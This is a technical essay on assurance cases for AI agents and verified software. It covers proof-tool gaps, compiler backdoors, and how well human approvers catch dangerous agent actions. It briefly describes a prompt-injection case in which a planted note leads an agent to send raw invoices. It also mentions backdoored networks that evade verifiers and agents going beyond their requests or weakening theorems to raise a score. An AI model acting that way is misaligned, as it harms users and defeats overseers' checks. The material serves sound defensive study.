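AI agents wrote most of the proofs and many intermediate statements for Ho and colleagues, so human reviewers could concentrate on the formal standards, the descriptions of processor instructions and the wording of the final theorems. Verifying one part of the ML-KEM key-agreement scheme originally took about six months. Adding a new algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review. The proofs don't cover side channels, so the SymCrypt team tests the compiled program for known leaks.

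### The Hax study

Hax, the tool that Cryspen uses for libcrux, translates Rust into F*, another proof language. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* summarises Kobeissi's study of how the translation can go wrong. Three parts of Hax have no proof of their own: a sequence of 35 rewriting phases, libraries that introduce 113 operations as axioms, and annotations that let developers add assumptions. Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate the resulting gaps:

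- **Loops.** When someone signs a message with ML-DSA, the program must discard candidate signatures that could reveal the secret key. If the developer has not told Hax why the loop eventually ends, F* can prove nothing about what the loop produces. It couldn't distinguish a correct loop from one that returned exactly the candidates it should have discarded. Another program, for ML-KEM, had a similar problem.
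- **Overflow.** A Rust program built for debugging stops when a number grows too large. A release build, which customers run, silently continues with the wrong number by default. Hax models the debugging build.
- **False assumptions.** The instruction `assume!` does nothing in the running program but adds an axiom in F*. One program set a bit that it should have cleared, then assumed that the bit was clear. F* could derive anything from this contradiction, so it accepted everything that followed.
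- **Undefined operations.** The ChaCha20 cipher rotates the bits of its data by fixed amounts. The F* library doesn't define what a rotation computes, so F* would also accept a program that rotated by the wrong amounts.

F* fully accepted three of the five programs. The two with loops failed for an unrelated technical reason, but Symbolic Software reports that projects using Hax often configure the build system to accept such modules without checking them.

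Kobeissi constructed these programs deliberately, so they show what Hax can miss but not how often it misses something in practice. The third requires a developer to write a false assumption. An assurance case could guard against that by listing every use of `assume!`, as it could for the similar instruction that the agent misused in Philipp's project. Symbolic Software acknowledges that Hax provides genuine proofs for simple arithmetic and for loops that run a fixed number of times, and that the default behaviour for loops needs only a one-line fix. The overflow problem isn't unique to Hax. Aeneas treats overflow as a failure, and Ho and colleagues prove that no failure occurs if callers meet the stated conditions. Their trust assumptions include that callers meet those conditions.

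### When the compiler is wrong

On 30 July 2023, attackers took tens of millions of dollars from several pools of money on Curve, an exchange that runs on Ethereum. Each pool's source code put a single lock on all the functions that move money, so that nobody could enter one while another was running. But three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function a separate lock. An attacker could begin a withdrawal and, before the pool had finished updating its records, call the deposit function, which was still unlocked. As Baek points out, a proof about the source code would have certified the lock if it assumed that the compiler was correct.

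Baek ran the attack on the faulty bytecode in a model of Ethereum, then proved that the lock works in bytecode from a corrected compiler. Developers can also remove a compiler from the trusted base by proving that a particular compiled file matches its source, as the team behind the seL4 operating-system kernel did in 2013, or by using a compiler already proved correct. Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported in 2011 that they had found more than 325 bugs. They tested one of the compilers, CompCert, for about six years of processor time. Most of CompCert has a machine-checked proof, and the faults they found were in the parts that no proof covered.

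In his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a C compiler sabotaged to add a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiled it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the alteration, so he added a second one that made the compiler put both alterations into every new copy of itself. He could then restore the original source code, and every later copy of the compiler would still add the password. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

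Reproducible builds, in which the same source, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file, address part of this problem. Other people can build the program themselves and compare their file with the developers' file, which would expose a build machine that had added something. But if everyone used Thompson's compiler, the comparison would reveal nothing because they would all get the same bad file.

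A second compiler can expose it. In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a method called diverse double-compiling. Let S be the source code of the suspect compiler A, let T be an unrelated compiler, and write X(S) for the file that compiler X produces from S:

1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler: B = T(S).
2. Compile the same source with the result: C = B(S).
3. Compare C with A(S), the file the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

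B and A will be different files, because T and A generate different machine code. But if A has not been tampered with, both behave as S describes, so they should produce identical files when they compile S. If A contains Thompson's alterations, A(S) will contain them and C will not, unless T contains the same alterations. The method needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and it shows only that A matches its source code. It would not have caught the Vyper fault, which was a mistake in the source.

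### Build inputs and the state of the live system

The shop's case should identify the exact archive or commit that the build used, as well as the compiler, its settings and the libraries. In March 2024, Andres Freund discovered a back door in two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The attacker had put an essential part of it in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed that part, and rebuilding the program from the archive would have reproduced the back door.

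After the build, the theorem's conditions still have to hold on the live system. One of Baek's theorems concerns WETH9, a contract that holds about 2.16 million ether, Ethereum's currency, and issues tokens in exchange. The theorem shows that holders can withdraw their ether if the contract's records satisfied certain conditions at the start. Baek proved that a freshly deployed copy satisfies them. Checking the live contract, which dates from 2017, would require a complete list of its stored data, and Baek has not assembled one.

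Earlier theorems about a different contract assumed that certain Ethereum system programs contained no bytes of a particular kind. One of those programs contained such bytes, so the theorems, although correctly proved, did not apply to the real network. Baek proved the assumption false and replaced it with one that the network satisfies.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and the other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found none in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered.

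Most of the faults in the shim layer involved a false assumption about the outside world. One system gave inconsistent results when the network delivered the same message twice, and another could lose data if the computer crashed while saving a snapshot. One of the faulty tools reported that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed. Such a fault is particularly dangerous because it can affect every proof the tool handles.

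The study covers only three systems, all built by researchers, and doesn't compare them with similar unverified systems. It is still good evidence about where to look for bugs. If the shop has a week to test its verified guard, it should probably spend most of that time on the code that reads requests from the network and writes refunds to the database. It should also give the prover a deliberately false theorem to confirm that the build fails.

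Models of a design have a similar problem, because programmers may implement something slightly different. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) combines detailed models of the changed parts of ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, with rougher models of the rest. This exposed six severe bugs, and the ZooKeeper developers accepted the fixes.

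### Testing a program against its model

When nobody can prove that a program matches its model, developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, which is called conformance testing. Baek's model of Ethereum passes 34,205 official test cases, and Baek also compared one of its predictions with the live network. The theorem about WETH9 includes a formula for exactly how much gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) a withdrawal uses. The formula was right for all 3,748 comparable withdrawals over about four days. Those transactions exercised only a small part of the model, but they tested it against software that other people wrote.

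*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) applies conformance testing to a system that controls what AI agents may do. McCann works for Mashin, which makes the system. The proofs, in the proof assistant Rocq, show that an agent can affect the outside world only after a permission check. They assume that the real runtime follows the model. To test this, McCann generated over 70,000 random sequences of requests, 10,000 for each of seven properties. On the 188th input, the model allowed a command that the runtime refused, because two parts of the program used different names for the same permission. After the developers fixed this, the tests found no more disagreements.

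By the formula for clean test runs, 10,000 passes put the failure rate for one property below 0.03%, at 95% confidence, for requests like those the generator produces, but an attacker would choose different requests. McCann is also unclear about what the tests ran. The main text describes a comparison with the production runtime, but the limitations section describes tests of a reference interpreter, a short program copied from the model, and "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the platform the product runs on). The bug was in the runtime's own list of permissions, which suggests that the tests reached at least some production code. McCann also claims to meet the standard of evidence that seL4 set, but seL4's developers proved that their C code follows its specification, which is much stronger evidence than testing.

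*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that text from a web page or a tool can reach an AI agent's sensitive actions only if somebody has confirmed that exact text for that tool. The proof applies to executions that use only a fixed set of memory operations. It assumes that the system labels the source of each item correctly, that stored items never change, and that the confirmation screen displays the text faithfully. Ordinary software has to make these assumptions true. A screen that cut off the end of a long payment instruction would defeat the guarantee without contradicting the theorem, so conformance tests should cover the screen too.

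### Neural networks and rounding

Some verifiers can prove that no small change to an image will alter how a neural network classifies it. They usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. In the common 64-bit format, the order of the operations can change the answer:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

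Double-precision floating point cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, so the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. Neural networks add up thousands of numbers, and different chips and libraries add them in different orders, so rounding can give them different results.

Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited this to find slightly altered images that fooled a network even though a verifier had certified that no such images existed. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a back door that the verifier could not detect because of the verifier's own rounding errors. Szász and colleagues (2025) designed networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic on the computer that runs them, and found that these networks misled every verifier they tested. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the deployed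 computer may round differently.

These were deliberate attacks, and rounding will rarely change the answer of a network that wasn't built to exploit it, provided the result is not close to the borderline. For a safety claim, the developers can require a margin larger than any rounding error the deployed system could introduce. They then have to justify their bound on that error for the chips, libraries and number formats they use. Otherwise, the case should describe the result as proved for real-number arithmetic and list as an assumption that rounding does not change it.

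### A compiler fault in a language model service

In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its Claude models give worse answers during August and early September. One was a hidden fault in XLA, the compiler Anthropic used for Google's TPU chips. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the server calculates which tokens are most probable. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this step. The compiler fault sometimes made the method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

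In December 2024 the engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, in which parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and the most probable token could disappear. In August 2025 they corrected what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method. The fault was hard to reproduce because unrelated changes, such as switching on debugging tools, could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic's usual evaluations had not shown the decline that users were reporting. The engineers eventually switched to an exact method.

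The compiler fault did not alter the model files, so their hashes would have stayed the same. Test results for a language model apply to the model together with the compiler, chips and settings that ran it. If the refund shop's supplier offers the same model on three kinds of chip, and the shop tested it on one, the shop is assuming that the model behaves the same way on the other two. It could remove most of that assumption by running a sample of its tests on each kind of chip, and again after each change to the software that runs the model.

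### Tool qualification

Aviation standards require evidence about some of the tools that developers use. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a developer must qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required activity if nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion standard from 2011, DO-330, specifies what qualification involves. It has five levels, and the required level depends on how critical the software is and what harm the tool could do. For the most critical software, the levels are:

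| What could go wrong | Level |
|---|---|
| The tool puts an error into the aircraft's software | 1 (strictest) |
| The tool misses an error, and the developer has used its results to justify dropping some other activity | 4 |
| The tool misses an error in the one activity it automates | 5 |

At level 5, the developer states what the tool must do on the project and shows that it does so in the setting where people will use it, without needing to know how the manufacturer developed it. At level 1, the developer also needs evidence about the tool's development, similar to that for the most critical aircraft software. Qualification covers a particular version and use, so a tool qualified for one project may need more work before another can rely on it.

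A language model that writes code could hardly meet level 1, because nobody can write a complete set of requirements for it. But the rule applies only to unverified output, so the developer doesn't have to qualify the model if people or other tools fully verify the code. Aircraft developers normally treat compilers the same way, testing the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler.

The refund shop does not have to follow DO-330, but it can use the same principle to decide which tools need evidence. It needs no evidence for the AI model that wrote the proof about the guard, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. It does need evidence for the kernel, the tool that translated the guard into Lean, and the compiler. If the shop tests only a debugging build, nothing checks the compiler's output for the release build that customers use. Running the same tests on the release build would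 provide some evidence about the compiler and take little extra work.

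## Human operators and reviewers

The refund shop depends on people as well as tools. Someone chose the $200 limit, and someone approves the refunds above it. Someone compared the guard's specification with the shop's written policy, someone controls the key that signs the log, and someone should react when the guard raises an alarm. A single entry for "staff oversight" would be too vague to check, because each job asks something different of the person doing it:

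| Role | What has to be true | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting policy and permissions | They understand what each rule lets through, have the authority to decide, and control every change | A log of changes, and exercises in which they predict what a rule will allow |
| Approving single actions | They see the exact action and its relevant history, have time to think, gain nothing from saying yes, and can refuse without suffering for it | Planted bad requests, decision times, records of refusals |
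| Reviewing specifications | They know both the subject and the formal language, and did not write the specification | Planted errors, or a second specification that someone else derived from the same requirement |
| Holding keys | They are honest, nobody else can use the key, and they know what they are signing | A comparison of signatures with authorised requests, or a rule that two people must sign |
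| Responding to alarms | They notice the alarm, recognise the problem, and can act before it does harm | Unannounced drills with realistic alarms, timed from the first signal |

Competence is the easiest of these conditions to document, and probably the least informative. A training certificate doesn't show that an employee has four minutes to spend on each request, or that the approval screen gives them the facts they need. Employees can also have formal authority to refuse requests but be unable to use it in practice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people struggle to oversee an AI system in an organisation where they do not feel safe disagreeing with it. If the shop makes employees justify every refusal but no approvals, it should expect few refusals.

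People also switch from approving actions to setting policy without noticing, as when they click "don't ask again" on an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either clicked that button for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts. Almost half of the active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

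### The operator in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents that can write their own tools and start other agents. Its trusted computing base includes the human operator "when an approval or release is accepted", where a release is permission to send particular sensitive data to a particular recipient. This condition is well chosen because an operator who refuses every request stops the agent from working but can't cause a forbidden action. A claim that the agent takes no forbidden actions therefore depends on the operator only when they accept a request. A claim that the agent will restart a failed server within ten minutes would also depend on the operator's refusals and delays.

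In this design, an action can go ahead only if the operator approves it, the agent has a matching permission, and the action stays within the task's limits and budget. A release covers one exact set of data and one recipient, and the runtime uses it up when sending the data. These restrictions limit the damage a careless approval can do, but they don't make the approval more likely to be right.

The list also includes any administrator who can edit the database directly and any graphical interface that operators use, just as the refund shop's list includes its approval screen. Yingqi Zhang does not trust the text an operator types in reply to a question, and assumes that an attacker may control it. That seems prudent, since people paste text from emails and web pages.

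### Automation bias

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed psychological research on people who supervise automated systems and described two related problems. Automation complacency occurs when people with several tasks check a usually reliable system too little. Automation bias occurs when people let a system's advice replace their own judgement, so they miss problems the system doesn't point out (errors of omission) or follow its advice when it is wrong (errors of commission). Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and also teams. Training alone did not prevent the errors, so an assurance case that relies on "experienced reviewers who have completed automation bias training" has weak support.

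### How often people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Neither number measures how carefully people check, because if one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, though people can reject a plan without thinking it dangerous.

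To measure how closely reviewers pay attention, an experimenter has to show them requests already known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

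Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. Testers may also protect a practice environment less carefully than their own files. The decline over a session is the most useful finding for an assurance case, because it suggests that any figure for an approver's performance needs a limit on how many requests they have already seen. Replacing the approver with a classifier puts the classifier in the trusted base, and it has its own error rate. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

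Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if the reviewers are much more careful than the testers were, so an assurance case that follows it should show that they are.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40% of these excessive actions (96 of 238). Those 96 approvals include 30 for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the rate was 32%.

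Another 35 participants began by setting standing rules. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask", which postpones the decision, for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 excessive requests they were asked about (67%). Participants reported a high level of control whichever method they used, so an operator's feeling of control is poor evidence of actual control. The task took about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake, so the exact rates may differ when people use their own accounts.

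How well human approval works depends heavily on what the approver sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and an ordinary approval screen does not show what is in the file.

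Eighty volunteers each reviewed requests on one of four screens, and half of the requests on each screen were forbidden. Participants who saw only a short description of each action approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Those who saw its exact details approved 43%, and those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log approved 33%. The fourth screen showed the same facts as the third, but connected the relevant events and stated their combined effect, and approvals fell to 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

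The fourth screen also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds, and the share of legitimate requests that participants refused from 8% to 14%. It relies on a monitor to trace where the data came from, so the monitor is part of the trusted base. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, and any violation it misses does not appear on the approver's screen.

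Reports of problems in real use are consistent with these experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time, and fatigue.

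### Reviewing finished work

Reviewers of code and specifications have more time than someone facing a prompt, but the errors they look for are often harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

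Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-described beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, although some of that time presumably went into fixing it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence of a review's quality, and time spent seems to be somewhat better evidence.

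Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In experiments reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 8.6% of 303 participants realised that a compromised agent was misleading them.

| Study and setting | People | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | 1,053 | One dangerous command | 14% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | Seven excessive actions each | 60% |
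| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | Six forbidden actions each | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 20 | Six forbidden actions each | 76% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, code review | 36 | Two hidden defects each | 39% |

This table does not provide a general figure for "human approval" that an assurance case could use, because the studies differ in their participants, tasks, screens and share of bad requests. Half of the requests were forbidden in one study, while only a single request was dangerous in another. The second study is closer to what most approvers face at work.

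### Pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, after Boeing had made and tested assumptions about how pilots would respond to a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concerns MCAS, a flight-control function that adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

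Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it made four assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
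- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined the design's safety requirements, so those requirements depended on the pilots.

Boeing tested how pilots responded. In a flight simulator, its engineers moved the tail as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, up to the function's limit. But they did not simulate the faults that could set off MCAS, such as a wrong sensor reading, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without the warnings that a faulty sensor would also cause.

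On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

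On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced similar warnings. They discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was already out of balance, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

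The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had noted that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

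Boeing had written down its assumptions and run a relevant test, which is more than the refund shop has done for its approvers. But the test started with the symptom, and it should have started with the cause. To find out whether staff can cope with a failed guard, the shop should make the guard fail in a copy of the system and let staff receive all the resulting alarms, customer complaints and error messages at the same time.

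### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which generally include those that rank job applicants but probably not one that handles refund complaints. Article 14 of the EU AI Act tells the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

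- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A different article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

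These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Telling them about automation bias is a reasonable step, but the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggests it won't be enough. A company with a manual and a stop button might believe it has complied, but the word "effectively" in the article gives a regulator or auditor good reason to ask for measurements as well.

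### A safeguard, or someone to blame

People who favour human approval can point out that approvers in all these studies stopped some harmful actions, and that people notice problems nobody wrote a rule for. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate their users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, eventually cut off the electric trim, and landed safely.

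Critics reply that an approver can also protect the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them, yet the policies make it easier to justify using flawed algorithms. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB examined whether the designers' assumptions had been justified. It emphasised that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

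The critics seem right about approvers whom nobody has tested. Suppose the shop's model proposes 100 fraudulent refunds a year, and staff catch them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers. About 86 would still go through. The shop's claim that staff approve refunds would still be true, and the record would help establish who authorised each one. But the shop could not use staff approval as a reason to leave out another safeguard against fraud. An approver who has the time and authority to refuse, and whose performance the shop has measured, is a real safeguard, though often weaker than people expect.

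### Measuring the assumption

The most direct test of human reviewers is to plant faults and count how many they catch. Airport security has long done this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage, then tells screeners whether they found them. The refund shop could create false complaints whose refunds go to test accounts, so that no money leaves the company if someone approves one. It should tell staff that planted complaints exist, but not when to expect one.

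The shop also has to count how many legitimate requests staff refuse, because someone who refuses everything would catch every planted request. By the formula for clean test runs, an employee would have to catch 29 planted requests in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of requests like those. At two a week, that would take about 15 weeks. The shop could finish sooner by pooling results across the team, but the team's average might look good even if one person approves everything.

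Planted faults can make people look more careful than they normally are. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching pictures for a target missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. So the shop should plant few faults. It should also leave long gaps between them, because alertness seems to fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a test run soon after an incident will overstate how careful people normally are.

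The planted faults should resemble the harm named in the claim. A fake request for a $50,000 refund to an unknown account is a poor test if real fraudsters ask for $240 and attach a convincing photograph. Someone other than the approvers' manager should write the planted requests, based on past incidents and methods an attacker might try. The same approach works for other roles. A specification reviewer could receive a version with two ingredients in the wrong order, like the mistake in Philipp's SSH module, and a key holder could receive an unauthorised signing request.

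The system should enforce a limit on each approver's workload. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants using the best screen typically took 33 seconds per prompt. At that rate, a developer who gets 200 prompts a day would need almost two hours to review them. If the shop has tested its approvers at 30 requests a day, the thirty-first should wait until the next day or go to a colleague. Approving it automatically would remove the safeguard on the busiest days, when a fraudster is most likely to try.

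If the measured catch rate is too low, adding a second approver may help less than it seems. Two people who each catch 13.6% of bad requests would together catch 25% if their errors were independent, and fewer if both look at the same uninformative screen. Improving the screen or sending people fewer requests will often help more. The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the screen, the workload or the model. Even a better model may make approvers less careful, because they will see fewer mistakes.

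## What to record about each assumption, with a worked example

The refund shop's test results for its approvers go out of date when the screen, the workload or the model changes, but its assurance case may still cite the old figures. An assurance case therefore needs an entry for each assumption, detailed enough for someone to notice when the assumption stops being true.

### Nine fields

An entry begins with one sentence stating the assumption and an identifier that never changes, so that other documents can refer to it. Nine fields follow:

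| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Exact component and version | Evidence about one version may not apply to the next |
| Claims that need it | People know which conclusions to withdraw if it turns out to be false |
| What fails if it is false | The size of the harm determines how much evidence is worth collecting |
| Grounds for believing it | Readers can tell a proof from a test, a recorded decision or a guess |
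| Who answers for it | Somebody has to investigate warnings and decide what to do |
| What observation would show it false | A statement that nothing could contradict can't be checked |
| How somebody watches for that | The observation is useless if nobody would see it |
| When it lapses | Old evidence doesn't stay in the case by default |
| What happens then | People agree on a response before they are under pressure to carry on |

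The field for a contrary observation is often the hardest to fill in. No particular observation would contradict "Reviewers are careful", but a catch rate below 90% in the next test would contradict "Reviewers catch at least 90% of planted invoices". If the author can't think of a contrary observation, the assumption probably needs rewording.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a similar format for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine part of a case if they were true. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and turned them into a one-page card that covers the affected claim, the rationale, the trigger, the component, the response and the remaining risk. They found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work" and were too vague to use.

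One of the cards Gohar and colleagues completed concerns a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety case assumed that several sensors would be more reliable than one. They explain on the card that when individual sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify errors they share. Their proposed remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun but doesn't address radar clutter, which they list as another cause. The card's monitoring field doesn't describe any monitoring.

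Their template records when somebody found a defeater but has no expiry date. To protect privacy, it asks for contributors' expertise instead of their names. An entry for an assumption should include an expiry date and name a responsible person, or at least a job title. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) covers the evidence that organisations exchange about their AI agents. Each of its records includes an issuer, an expiry time, a rule for checking the record, and a consequence if the check fails. Anyone who disputes a record has to cite its identifier and give grounds, and the dispute stays visible until somebody resolves it.

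### L3M's named assumptions

The developers of the agent runtime L3M write some of their assumptions into the theorems themselves. What Eisenach and colleagues call a named assumption is a statement about the world, written in Lean together with the observations that would show it false. A theorem that needs the assumption must take it as an explicit hypothesis. For example, L3M saves a file's old contents in Git before an agent changes the file, so that it can undo the change. In simplified form, with invented names, the theorem looks like this:

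```
theorem undo_restores_file
    (h : GitReturnsTheBytesItHashed) :
    restore (save contents) = contents
```

The second line is the assumption. It is part of the theorem's statement, so anyone who reads the theorem sees it, and anyone who uses the theorem must supply it. An axiom would be easier to miss because it appears only in the axiom report.

This assumption also holds only for a limited time, because Git eventually deletes saved contents that nothing refers to any more. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M can restore a file only until then. After the deletion, the undo no longer works, even though the theorem is still correct.

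Their table of main guarantees has a column headed "Rests on", which also notes what each proof leaves open. Four of the seven rows, in plain words, are:

| Guarantee | Rests on |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's directories | Lean's kernel, for the text of the path. L3M checks links to other places when the tool runs |
| An agent receives a token only for something its grant allows | Lean's kernel. Checks during the build, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |
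| A group of agents can't spend more than the budget of the agent at its head | Lean's kernel, for one round of lending |
| L3M can restore a file that an agent has changed | Lean's kernel, and the assumption about Git |

For each main claim, a tool determines from the proof whether the claim depends on the kernel alone, on compiled evaluation or on a named assumption. The developers therefore can't leave out a named assumption by accident, but the tool can only find what is written into the theorem. For operations that are supposed to change nothing, L3M's records refer to the relevant checks and assumptions by name, but Lean does not check that the real operations behave that way. David and colleagues' work on security agents likewise lists the requirements for a real deployment separately from what Lean has checked.

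Eisenach and colleagues also want someone other than the AI agent working on a program to hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, and to examine the assumptions behind every proposed change. Otherwise, an agent trying to improve the program's score could weaken a theorem or add an assumption, and the build would still succeed. The same rule suits the list of assumptions in an assurance case, where a team facing a deadline shouldn't be able to add an assumption without someone else agreeing to it.

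### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented food wholesaler that receives 20,000 supplier invoices a year and uses an AI agent to help pay them. All the figures are invented too. The process has five steps:

1. A language model reads the invoice, compares it with the purchase order, requests a payment and writes a summary.
2. A reviewer in the accounts department sees the request and the summary, and approves or rejects the payment.
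3. If the reviewer approves, an approval service signs a record of the amount, the recipient's account and the invoice number.
4. A guard checks the signature and sends exactly that payment to the bank.
5. A log service signs a record of the approval and the payment. Every morning, a program compares the log with the bank statement.

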